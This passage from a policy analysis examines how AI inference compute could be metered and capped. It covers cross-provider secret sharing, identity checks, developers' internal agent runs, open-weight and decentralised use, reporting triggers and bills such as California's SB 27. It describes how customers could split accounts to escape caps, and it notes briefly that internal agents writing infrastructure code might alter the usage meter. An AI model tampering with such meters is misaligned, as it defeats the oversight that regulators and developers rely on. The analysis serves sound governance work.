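In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) suggest two ways to share less customer information. Cloud providers could tell the US government every six months how much compute they had contracted to each region, without naming customers. A sudden rise in small contracts from one country might be a sign of splitting. For customers close to the threshold, providers could use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that finds the names two lists have in common without revealing the rest.

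One common version of the method works like this:

1. Providers A and B each convert their customers' tax numbers into large numbers with the same public formula.
2. A raises each of its numbers to a secret power a, and B raises each of its own to a secret power b. They use a form of arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly work out the power from the result.
3. They exchange lists, and each raises the other's numbers to its own secret power.
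4. A customer on both lists now has the same value on each, because (xᵃ)ᵇ = (xᵇ)ᵃ. All the other values look random.

Exchanging ordinary hashes would not be safe, because a US tax number has only nine digits and anyone could hash every possibility.

Once providers have found a shared customer, they can add up its use without revealing their individual figures. Suppose the cap is a billion tokens a month and the customer has used 600 million at A, 500 million at B and 400 million at C. Each provider splits its figure into three random parts that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. In millions of tokens, the parts might be:

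| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's figure | 250 | 900 | −550 | 600 |
| B's figure | −300 | 420 | 380 | 500 |
| C's figure | 710 | −640 | 330 | 400 |
| Published sum | 660 | 680 | 160 | 1,500 |

Each provider publishes only the sum of the parts it holds. The three sums add up to 1.5 billion, which is over the cap, and no provider has disclosed its own figure. A real system would let the numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, so that the parts reveal nothing. Providers could convert tokens to FLOP before splitting them. Outsiders couldn't use the published total to work out the size of one provider's model, because it combines all the providers' figures.

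The same method works for rates. Adding up the providers' figures for the same hour would expose a developer who trains at ten providers at once so that its usage rate looks low at each one.

These methods have limits. With only two providers, each can subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's. If providers compare only customers who have used at least half the cap, someone with ten providers can use almost five times the cap without appearing on any list. A customer who registers a different company at each provider will have a different tax number at each, so the lists won't match, and pooling depends on the ownership checks that are hardest to do.

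### Objections to identity checks

In *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products*, a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, Kelly and Saade (2025) respond to a proposed US rule on identifying foreign cloud customers. They argue that checking every customer's identity mainly at sign-up would cost a great deal and reduce risk very little. Attackers open accounts, use them and abandon them before anyone investigates, and some leave accounts idle for long periods or imitate normal use. Resellers complicate the problem further, since they usually know who the subscriber is but can't see what the subscriber does.

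Kelly and Saade instead propose that providers manage risk for as long as an account exists and work together in a consortium. They recommend federated learning, in which each provider trains a shared detection model on its own records and sends the others only changes to the model. The consortium would start with US cloud providers and later admit reputable foreign providers and security firms. They advise against making government agencies standing members.

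Their argument is convincing about catching hackers but less so about a usage cap, because a model that detects suspicious behaviour doesn't identify the customer whose tokens a regulator would need to add up. Most members of the working group behind the report came from cloud providers, which would have to pay for the checks, and Microsoft paid for part of the work. Even the proposed rule's exemption for providers with good abuse controls would not have covered foreign customers' AI training runs.

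Privacy is a stronger objection for individuals than for companies. Egan and Heim point out that companies already give ownership details to banks. But an API customer may be one person, and the provider may store that person's passport details alongside everything they have asked a model. A thief or a court could then obtain both. A separate company could check the passport and give the provider only a confirmation and a permanent code for that person. If every provider received the same code for a person, anyone who obtained several providers' records could link that person's accounts. Giving each provider a different code would prevent this, but then only the checking company could match a customer across providers.

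The cost of tying accounts to customers could also reduce competition. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions in the United States spent $40.7 billion in 2022 on complying with rules against financial crime. They expect the cost for compute to be low, because only a few large providers would have to check a few large customers. That reasoning doesn't apply to APIs, where a small company hosting open models would need much the same system as Google but have far fewer customers to pay for it. An exemption for small hosts would help them, but customers who split their usage across accounts to avoid limits could then move to the exempt hosts.

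Sharing customer data could also break competition law. US authorities have said that properly designed exchanges of information about cybersecurity threats are unlikely to do so, which Egan and Heim find encouraging. Figures for how much each customer buys are much closer to the information that competition law aims to stop competitors from sharing. Egan and Heim suggest reporting only to the government, which would reduce that risk, although the government would then hold the customer list if the totals named customers.

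Finally, identity checks may cut off access for people who lack accepted documents or come from certain countries. US cloud companies have objected that special checks on foreign customers would cause friction with allies. Once a provider has recorded its customers' nationalities, a government can also order it to refuse customers of particular nationalities.

The United States gave such an order in June 2026, when it banned foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic halted access, according to Good Morning America's *Anthropic halts access to powerful AI model* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the company restored access worldwide about two weeks later, after the government relaxed the controls. A provider that doesn't know its customers' nationalities can obey such an order only by shutting out everyone. Identity checks would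 have let Anthropic keep serving Americans, but they would also have made the ban on everyone else easier to maintain.

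## Computing that no customer budget covers

Some computing has no account for identity checks to tie to an owner. A company that develops models can run them on its own chips without billing anyone, and so can a person who downloads a model. At OpenAI and Anthropic, work that serves no customer uses about half of the compute or more.

### What developers run for themselves

A developer uses compute to train models, test ideas in smaller experiments, generate training data and run agents that write code and do research. The developer bills no customer for this work, so an auditor has no invoice or payment to compare with the usage record.

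OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 shows how large such a job can be. The problem, which carries a million-dollar prize, asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down, and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, produced by an internal system, that they can. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) puts the number of agents at 10,000. Willison (2026), in a blog post also called *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's figures for the run: about 88 hours, 2.7 million messages and 130 billion output tokens, or 13 million tokens per agent. The agents used about 300 billion output tokens across all the problems OpenAI tried, including this one.

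A customer could not have done this on an ordinary account, which has spending and rate limits that OpenAI's researchers did not face. Willison calculates that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, so the Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million. A customer in OpenAI's highest published tier would have hit the $200,000 monthly cap in under three hours. The rate limit would not have stopped the run, since the agents averaged about 25 million output tokens a minute and that tier allows 40 million.

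The run used much less compute than its cost suggests. If the model had 100 billion active parameters, the size assumed earlier for PayPal's models, generating 130 billion tokens would take

1.3 × 10¹¹ tokens × 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token = 2.6 × 10²² FLOP

That is roughly a four-thousandth of 10²⁶ FLOP. PayPal's traffic would take between most of a day and a week to use as much, depending on how much of it comes from caches. About 600 H100s could have generated the tokens in 88 hours at 14% of their peak rate, the figure cited earlier for DeepSeek's servers. Input tokens and attention would add to the total, and a model five times as large would need about 3,000 chips. Even then, the job could go unnoticed in a large developer's monthly total, although it settled a 90-year-old question.

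### How developers divide their compute

The best figures come from Anthropic's filing to go public. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of that went to research and development, and an estimated less than a third went to serving customers. A perfect count of every customer's tokens would therefore miss more than two thirds of Anthropic's compute spending.

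Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, a split of about 60 to 40. It estimated that OpenAI's compute that year was split roughly evenly between the two.

The two companies' shares aren't strictly comparable. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Anthropic pays for the compute when a partner cloud sells access to Claude, whereas OpenAI did not pay for its cloud partners' equivalent compute before 2026. Epoch AI follows each company's accounting, so its figure for OpenAI leaves out some customer use of a kind that it counts for Anthropic. Spending also differs from FLOP, and Epoch AI notes that a dollar of research may buy fewer operations than a dollar of training because experiments use the chips less efficiently.

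Training thresholds cover little of this internal use. Epoch AI found that final training runs, which produce the released models, accounted for a small share of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. A regulator who counted only those runs and every customer's tokens would miss experiments and internal agents.

That gap may well grow. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing as saying that the core of Anthropic's business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Internal agents would do most of that research.

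When a developer rents chips from a cloud provider, the provider can still count the chip-hours, but its records combine usage by the developer's customers and researchers. Chips that a developer runs in its own buildings are outside the provider's count. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic intends to set up its own data centres.

### Internal budgets that outsiders could check

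A developer could put its own staff and agents under usage budgets and let outside assessors inspect the records. It would begin by assigning every chip-hour to a purpose:

total chip-hours = customers + training + experiments + internal agents + idle time

The total comes from the number of chips and the length of the month, so a developer could hide internal agents only by overstating another category. The assessor could check the customer share against billing records and the idle share against power readings.

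Totals alone would not reveal a run like the one on Navier–Stokes. A developer with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A run on 600 chips for 88 hours uses about 53,000 of them, or 0.07%, which is far less than the error in any such total. The assessor would need a record of each large run, including its purpose, its model and who approved it.

PayPal's gateway already has a suitable tool, which Sasidharan and colleagues call a workflow budget. It limits what one workflow may spend across all of its users, and it applies on top of each person's own budget. The cap is part of a signed credential that the software sends with its requests. A developer could give all 10,000 agents in a run credentials with the same run number and one shared cap. When the run reached the cap, the gateway would stop it until somebody approved more spending.

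The approval would have to come quickly to be useful. OpenAI heard on Tuesday 1 September that other people had solved two of the prize problems. Its agents had their proof on Saturday, 88 hours after the first of them started, which puts the start no later than Wednesday morning. An assessor who read a monthly report would have learned of the run weeks after it ended. Requiring advance notice of runs above a certain number of tokens would give the assessor a chance to ask questions, but it would also slow research that a company believes it is racing to finish.

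An internal budget is also easier to raise than a customer's. A customer has to pay for more tokens, while a research director can move chips from one project to another without a payment. The informative record is therefore the log of changes to the cap, which could show an assessor that a run began with permission for 10 billion tokens and ended with permission for 130 billion.

Showing that the log is complete is the hardest part. Researchers who develop a model usually have direct access to the chips and can run it without going through a gateway. Agents that write the developer's infrastructure code might also be able to change the meter. The developer could reduce both problems by keeping the log on machines that neither researchers nor agents can alter, and by having the assessor compare it with the records of the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips. The developer would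 need to explain any job that ran a model for hours without any logged tokens.

The assessor would have to keep the records confidential and publish only totals or breaches. OpenAI began its effort because of a rumour about other people's results, and a list of a rival's largest runs would be far more valuable.

Some of the people needed to check internal compute budgets may soon be in place. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that the company will host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside it, but will not slow its development unless the whole industry does. The evaluators could check these budgets if their access included scheduler records and run approvals. In Europe, according to Ansari, the AI Act applies to models that a company uses internally, with narrow exceptions, but nobody has worked out what that requires for individual inference requests.

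Even complete records from the leading developers would leave out much of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the operational supply at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Some of the rest runs models that anyone can download.

### What a user gives up by leaving metered services

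Open-weight models would matter little to a usage cap if they were years behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the delay by finding the date when a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on an index of benchmarks.

On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier releases lagged by similar amounts on the day their weights came out, from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to 130 days for DeepSeek's R1.

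Other measurements give somewhat longer delays. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, put the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide, and three months may understate the lag.

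A user facing a tight cap might accept either delay. A cap of a few million tokens would rule out most of the 14-hour tasks that the best closed models finished in AISI's cybersecurity tests. A model several months older with unlimited tokens could well be more useful than a capped newer one, if it gains as much from extra tokens as the models AISI tested. A strict cap on closed models could therefore push the heaviest users towards open models, where a regulator can count less of the usage.

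Raschka measures the delay using only models that the public can use, and he points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. The Navier–Stokes proof, for example, came from a model that OpenAI had not released. Customer meters therefore record no use of the most capable models, and they also miss some use of models a few months behind the best public ones.

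### Open models from a host or on rented chips

Use of a model with downloadable weights can still be metered. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported in October that Moonshot was already selling the model through its API, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, before it released the weights. Most people don't have a computer that can run a model this large, so they buy access from Moonshot or another company that hosts it. Every host counts tokens to bill its customers.

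Releasing a model's weights spreads its usage records across more companies. *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) reports that when Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, demand exceeded the company's computing capacity and it stopped accepting new subscriptions after three days. Once the weights were public, other organisations could serve the model on their own chips. A regulator would then have to collect records from all of them, including small firms and firms abroad. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) predicts that open models will win a growing share of the API market for repetitive automation, so the volume may be large.

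When a customer rents bare chips and installs the model, outsiders can no longer see the token count. The cloud provider still has a record of the chip-hours, but requests go straight to the customer's own software. At the speeds given earlier for R1 on H100s, generating 50 million tokens takes about 10 to 190 chip-hours and costs $12 to $220. The longest run would occupy one eight-chip server for about a day. Egan and Heim's proposed identity checks would start at orders costing tens of millions of dollars, so they would not apply to this customer.

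A regulator could still require large renters to keep their own token counts, and could compare those counts with the cloud provider's chip-hours and its power and network readings. This capacity check would leave as wide a margin for renters as it does for model providers.

Some cloud providers offer an arrangement in between, installing an open model on reserved chips and running it for the customer at an hourly price. Because the provider operates the software that answers requests, it could count tokens without reading them. It has no commercial reason to report the count while it charges by the hour, but it would need little new technology to do so if the law required it.

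### Models on a company's own hardware

When a company also owns the chips, neither a model provider nor a cloud provider has a record of its usage, but the company's own gateway may still have a good one. PayPal runs open-weight models on internal servers behind the same gateway it uses for Claude and Gemini, and Sasidharan and colleagues write that callers don't need to know where a model runs. Each request produces the same kind of usage record. PayPal also tags every model as proprietary or open-weight, so it could set one budget for all its open models.

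PayPal's gateway gives a more complete total than its suppliers could. A regulator who added up the records of every outside provider PayPal uses would miss whatever the company runs itself.

That part of the total is also harder to verify. An auditor can compare an outside provider's invoice with the gateway's log, but only the company sees the token counts from its own servers. The company also sets the price of the models it runs, and in both PayPal's software and LiteLLM, a price of zero would keep their use from counting towards a dollar cap. An engineer with direct access to the servers can also send requests that bypass the gateway.

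An auditor could compare the log with the company's chip purchases and electricity use. Ownership records are only a starting point, since a company may rent out chips it owns or leave them idle. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* separates its figures for who uses AI chips from those for who owns them because the two often differ.

None of these checks covers personal computers. The strongest open models currently need more memory than these machines have. Raschka lists Ergo at 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up 550 gigabytes even at 4 bits each, while a top gaming card has about 32 gigabytes. Smaller models do fit, and Ansari warns that compression keeps bringing abilities that once needed a data centre to consumer machines. He treats local use as a limit on what inference controls can cover. A chipmaker's sales figures could show how many capable machines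 exist, but counting what each one does would be impractical.

### Decentralised networks

People whose computers have too little memory for a large model can pool them to run it without a cloud or model provider. In one design, each computer holds a few of the model's layers. It receives a list of numbers for the current token, runs its layers and passes the result to the next computer. The last computer produces the new token, and the cycle repeats.

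Delay is the main cost. Suppose ten computers share a model and each step, including the trip across the internet, takes 50 milliseconds. A token then takes half a second, and a single agent would need about 290 days to generate 50 million tokens. A hundred independent attempts running at once would reach the same total in about three days, if every computer could keep up. For a model 10,000 numbers wide, with two bytes per number, each computer would have to send

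200 tokens per second × 20,000 bytes = 4 megabytes per second

A fast home connection can handle that. Pooled computers are therefore much better suited to many short attempts than to one long line of reasoning, which makes them less useful for the long tasks that most concern a safety regulator.

In a different design, each participant runs a whole model and sells access through a shared marketplace. The network must measure usage to pay its members, so the marketplace may hold a detailed count of requests or tokens. Systems like VeriLLM are designed to check that members did the work. But the marketplace often identifies users only by digital wallet addresses, and a user can create as many of these as they like. If a company coordinates the network, a law could treat it as a model provider and require it to identify large users. A volunteer network without payments may have no usage total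 for a regulator to request.

Some participants will use rented chips, and their cloud providers will have records of the chip-hours. Those records would list the hours under the participants who supplied the computers, not the people who sent the requests.

### Which meter covers which use

In this table, the chip-hours belong to whoever rents the chips, and the last column lists evidence from outside the three metering points.

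| Use | Customer's gateway | Model provider's API | Cloud chip rental | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer of a closed model | Tokens per person, if there is a gateway | Tokens per account | The provider's total chip-hours | Invoices and payments |
| Developer's training and experiments | None | None | Chip-hours, unless the developer owns the chips | Scheduler records, electricity |
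| Developer's internal agents | Tokens per run, if the developer sets up an internal gateway | Only requests sent through the ordinary API | Chip-hours, unless the developer owns the chips | Scheduler records, run approvals |
| Open model bought from a host | Tokens per person, if there is a gateway | The host's tokens per account | The host's total chip-hours | Invoices and payments |
| Open model on rented chips | Tokens, if the renter keeps a count | None | Chip-hours under the renter's name | Power and network readings |
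| Open model on a company's own servers | Tokens, except for requests that bypass the gateway | None | None | Chip purchases, electricity |
| Open model on a personal computer | None | None | None | Sales of capable machines |
| Decentralised network | Usually none | The marketplace's count, if it has one | Chip-hours for some participants, not for users | Wallet payments |

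## How laws and agreements could use usage budgets

A meter at a gateway, model provider or cloud has legal force only if a law imposes a duty based on its readings. A law could require a report when use is high, make metering a condition of a licence, or forbid use above a fixed amount. Governments could also accept the readings as evidence that a country is complying with an international agreement. Existing laws do none of this for inference. The four uses require very different degrees of accuracy.

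### Four legal uses and the error each can bear

| Legal use | What to count | Who reports | Tolerable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for reporting | Each customer's FLOP over a period, and its daily rate | Model providers and cloud providers | A factor of two or three |
| Condition of a licence | Use of the licensed model, by a method the licence names | The licence holder, with an outside auditor | About 30% |
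| Hard cap | Tokens on named models, before each request runs | The provider, which also enforces the cap | A few per cent |
| Evidence for an international agreement | All of a country's chip-hours, divided by purpose | Governments and chip owners, with foreign inspectors checking | Less than the smallest violation worth committing |

A mistaken trigger costs somebody a form, so a rough count will do. The regulator can allow for undercounting by setting the trigger low:

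trigger = level of concern ÷ largest likely undercount

If a regulator wants to hear about every customer who uses at least 10²² FLOP a month, and counts can be as low as a third of actual use, it should set the trigger at about 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP a month. The lower trigger would also produce more reports about smaller customers.

A licence gives the regulator more control, because the regulator can inspect the provider and withdraw permission. The most useful conditions may be those on metering, such as requiring the provider to refuse traffic when its meter fails, keep usage records for a set time and log every change to a cap. A 30% margin of error, which the European Commission allows in estimates of training compute, is a reasonable standard for the usage count, as long as the provider uses the same method every year.

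A hard cap needs a much more accurate count, because the meter reading decides whether a customer can keep working. If the cap is a billion tokens and the meter can read up to 30% too high or too low, the cap could take effect anywhere between 770 million and 1.43 billion tokens. A customer could therefore lose almost a quarter of its allowance or get 43% extra. A cap in tokens on named models avoids most of this error, since the provider counts those tokens directly and can reserve them before each request. A cap in FLOP would be subject to all the uncertainty of converting tokens to FLOP.

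International agreements would require the most accurate accounting. A country with a million H100s running at 30% of their peak performs about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year. If an agreement banned training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, a 10% error in the country's accounts could hide about nine runs of that size. The error would have to fall to about 1% to make even one run hard to hide. Token counts can't reach that accuracy, so they could only support other evidence, such as inspections and a reliable count of chips.

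An agreement would also have to settle which country counts a request. Ansari notes that a user in one country may send a query to a provider based in a second, which runs it in a third on chips from a company in a fourth. Counting the request where it runs would prevent double counting but leave out countries that only consume AI. According to work Ansari cites, many of these countries host little of the computing that trains models, so rules on deployment are their main leverage.

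### What existing rules measure

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set reporting thresholds for both total compute and compute per second. Companies had to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and computing clusters able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The EU AI Act, which is in force, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. Ansari compared the Act, the revoked order and a non-statutory UK code of practice, and found that none of them addresses inference.

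These thresholds leave out inference because they place duties on a model's developer according to the compute used to train it, while customers account for much of the compute used afterwards. They don't limit training either. A European developer may train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP if it meets the extra duties.

The EU Act uses a measure of reach in one place, Annex XIII, which lists grounds on which the Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk. One ground is high impact through reach, which is presumed when a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A draft statute by the policy analyst Dean W. Ball sets a threshold of 25 million monthly users in the United States, averaged over a year. Both thresholds count users without measuring how much each one uses the model, so in Ball's draft a person who asks one question a month counts the same as one who runs 10,000 agents.

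*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 both place their duties on developers. The defunct California bill SB 1047 would also have placed duties on compute providers and auditors. A law on usage budgets would need that wider scope, because providers and cloud companies hold the usage counts.

### Rules on foreign customers

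The nearest US federal attempt to regulate compute providers is the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, published in January 2024. It would require US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and their beneficial owners before opening an account, and to make foreign resellers do the same. The companies would have to keep the records for at least two years after the customer closed the account or last used it. The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, by which time one of the two executive orders behind it had been revoked.

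Even if finalized, the rule would not produce a usage total, because its identity records would include names, addresses, means of payment, and the IP address and time of each access, but not chip-hours. A separate part of the rule covers reports on the training of large AI models, and it defines training as only those processes in which a model learns from data. The rule also applies only to services on which customers can run software that is "not predefined", so it would cover a company that rents bare chips but probably not one that sells access to a finished model.

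A usage law could borrow two provisions from the proposal. The first makes providers responsible for checks by their resellers. The second defines a transaction to include arrangements designed to evade the proposal's restrictions on particular foreign countries and persons, and a usage law could treat account splitting the same way.

Export controls mostly concern the chips themselves, so a foreign company could use the cloud to rent chips it was not allowed to buy, as Heim and Egan pointed out in 2023. In May 2025, the Commerce Department warned that cloud companies may need a licence if they know that a customer in a country such as China will train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export-control law to remote access. The government's order of June 2026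 briefly barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. All of these measures depend on who the customer is or what the work is for, and none limits how much a permitted customer can use.

### Federal bills from late 2026

By early December 2026, Congress had three main proposals on frontier AI before it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

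The SAFE AI Act comes closest to creating a power over compute. Its sponsors, two House Democrats and one House Republican, released an outline in November. In their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), they promise civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. The draft text followed on 2 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service.

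Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, make companies set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is such an input, so CAISI could require a developer to set an internal usage budget for its research agents and stay within it. The draft would also place government evaluators inside companies, where they could read the scheduler records needed to check the budget.

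This power concerns development, so it would not obviously let CAISI limit how much inference a bank or a hospital buys. Emergency orders would be available almost at once, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law, in mid-2028 at the earliest.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, but a regulator would need further authority to make metering a condition of that approval. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Both bills rely on independent organisations to verify companies' claims, and these organisations could check usage records if the law gave them access. The White House has started to create demand for such checks. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

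### California's proposed cap on research compute

California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would set a compute budget. Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026, and the legislature has yet to consider it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that from April 2027 the bill would limit the share of a very large developer's compute that may go to frontier research and development. The bill leaves the percentage blank. The share includes training, experiments and running AI agents, so the bill would limit some inference. It would apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year.

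The formula is simple:

research share = operations used for research ÷ all operations

A developer can lower this share by selling more inference, without doing less research. If it uses 60 units of compute for research and 40 for customers, its share is 60%. Selling another 20 units would lower the share to 50%. A cap on the share also sets no absolute limit on research compute. If a developer's total compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, as the world's recently did, its research compute could grow just as fast under the same cap.

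The result also depends on how the developer measures operations, which the bill leaves to the developer. Lifland and colleagues warn that a company could choose the method and the assignment of chips that give the lowest share. Suppose 60,000 chips do research at 34% of their peak rate and 40,000 serve customers at 14%. Counting what the chips could have done gives a research share of 60%. Counting what they did gives

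(60,000 × 0.34) ÷ (60,000 × 0.34 + 40,000 × 0.14) ≈ 78%

With a cap of 65%, the developer would comply by one method and break the law by the other.

Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* says developers would have to report each month how they divide their compute among risk mitigation, research and customer service, subject to independent verification. But Lifland and colleagues point out that the verification would start only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and that the regulator would have no power to audit before then. Until that date, the state would have to accept the figures each developer calculated by its own method.

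They also expect developers to look for ways around the cap. A developer could do research with models trained on less than 10²⁵ FLOP, which the cap doesn't cover. It could also let start-ups do the research using its models, which is a form of account splitting between companies. The start-ups could then share the results with the developer, while the compute would be counted as customer use.

Lifland and colleagues nevertheless support the bill, and they advised one of its co-sponsors. They hope it might, "quite optimistically", gain a year or so for safety research and wider agreements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, also endorses it, but writes that a year earlier the risk of poor or overly aggressive implementation would have deterred him. Their case depends on how soon AI may automate its own research. People who expect that to take much longer have less reason to accept a cap that starts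 before anyone can check compliance.

### How ready the tools are

Any of these laws would depend on what providers can already do. Ansari's September 2026 taxonomy is the broadest survey of these capabilities. It covers twenty mechanisms: six that monitor use, seven that verify claims about it and seven that restrict it. Ansari rated each on a four-point scale, using documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, and chose the more cautious rating when sources disagreed.

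| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider runs the underlying technology commercially | 15 |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two to three years of integration or scaling | 2 |
| Requires R&D | Key parts are missing, for perhaps five to ten years | 2 |
| Speculative | Only an academic concept | 1 |

Token accounting and rate limits are the most ready, and a government could require either one soon. All four companies already return a usage record with each reply, publish numerical limits, and reject requests that exceed them. Attestation of inference is near-term because clouds already offer the protected hardware, although the model APIs don't expose it. Zero-knowledge proofs need more research, and measuring the energy use of single requests is speculative.

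These ratings concern availability, so Ansari also judged how well each mechanism would hold up against opponents. He considered opponents at three levels of capability in each of four roles: the developer of a model, the operator who runs it, the user, and someone who retrains it. Protection is best against users with few resources, with 13 of the 20 mechanisms adequate. Only six are adequate against users of medium capability, and three against the most capable users, such as intelligence services.

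Ansari rates none of the mechanisms adequate against a state that runs models itself, and rates 17 inadequate. Almost every mechanism relies on a provider to report honestly and apply its own limits. A state with its own chips and a copy of a model doesn't need that provider, so its requests don't pass through the provider's meter. Ansari gives partial ratings to attestation and signed records of agents' actions, because a state would have to compromise the signing keys to forge them.

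Rate limits receive the third partial rating, on the grounds that a state still has to use a commercial platform to operate at commercial scale. This rating seems generous, because a state that owns enough chips can reach that scale without a platform and set its own rate limits. Under an international agreement, the state under suspicion may be the one reporting its usage, so token accounting and rate limits offer little without inspections.

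These ratings are largely Ansari's own judgement. A second rater checked the readiness of seven mechanisms, agreed with Ansari on five, and was one step more cautious on the other two, which Ansari still counts as deployable. Cohen's kappa was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without it. The second rater did not check the 240 ratings against opponents. The ratings for token accounting and rate limits are the easiest to accept, because anyone can confirm them in the companies' documentation.

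### A sample reporting rule

A reporting trigger suits these tools best, since it tolerates rough counts and relies on technology that providers already run. A rule that covers both totals and rates might read:

1. Every company that runs models for others or rents out AI chips reports on its customers. A developer reports its own research as if it were a customer.
2. All accounts under common control count as one customer, including subsidiaries' accounts and purchases through a cloud.
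3. The company converts each customer's use into FLOP, leaving out cached input. Each request counts once, where the chips ran.
4. If a customer uses 10²¹ FLOP or more with one company in any 30 days, that company sends the regulator the customer's daily totals.
5. The regulator adds up the totals from all companies. A customer is a large user if it reaches 10²² FLOP in 30 days or 10²¹ in one day.
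6. A company that sees a customer reach the daily threshold notifies the regulator the next day. Once a large user has registered its normal level, further notices are due only when its daily use doubles.
7. Dividing use in order to avoid a report is an offence.

The second clause is adapted from Ball's draft, which adds up users across affiliates under common control. The 30-day period rolls forward each day, which closes the loophole that a fixed window would leave at the end of each month. The regulator receives totals and names but never prompts. This avoids part of the privacy problem with monitoring individual requests, which Ansari considers closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting.

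On a model with 100 billion active parameters, 10²² FLOP is enough to process about 50 billion tokens, which would cost $500,000 at $10 per million tokens. The reporting threshold for a single company is 10²¹ FLOP, so a customer would have to spread its usage across more than ten companies to reach 10²² FLOP without appearing in any report.

The daily threshold is meant to catch short, intense jobs. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run used roughly 2.6 × 10²² FLOP in 88 hours, on the same assumption about the model's size. It would have passed the daily threshold of 10²¹ FLOP in under three and a half hours, and the regulator would have learned of it the next day, while the agents were still working.

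PayPal, an ordinary large company, uses between 4 × 10²¹ and 4 × 10²² FLOP a day, depending on caching. It would pass the daily threshold every day, and its 30-day total would be at least twelve times the limit for a large user. It would still exceed that limit if its compute had been overestimated tenfold. PayPal would register once, and its providers would do most of the compliance work.

The regulator would learn little about risk from the report, because a single cyberattack would be indistinguishable from the normal variation in PayPal's traffic. Regulators can use the rule to identify heavy users, but not to detect individual dangerous tasks.

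The campaign in Anthropic's June letter split its usage across many accounts. At 5,000 tokens per exchange, on the same size of model, it would use about 1.9 × 10²² FLOP in 30 days. The average account would use less than a thousandth of the amount that requires a report, so the rule would fail completely if Anthropic treated the accounts as separate customers.

It wouldn't have to link all the accounts. Linking those behind 5% of the traffic would be enough for a first report, and linking those behind a little over half would reveal a large user. The daily threshold would help on the busiest day, when a similar campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges, or about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Linking a third of that day's traffic would be enough. On an average day of the June campaign, the whole network would have stayed below the daily threshold.

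Spreading the same work evenly over four providers would leave about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP at each. Every provider that had linked the accounts would still file a report, and the regulator could add up the four totals if the customer names matched. If the customer used a different shell company at each provider, the regulator would see four medium-sized customers instead of one large one.

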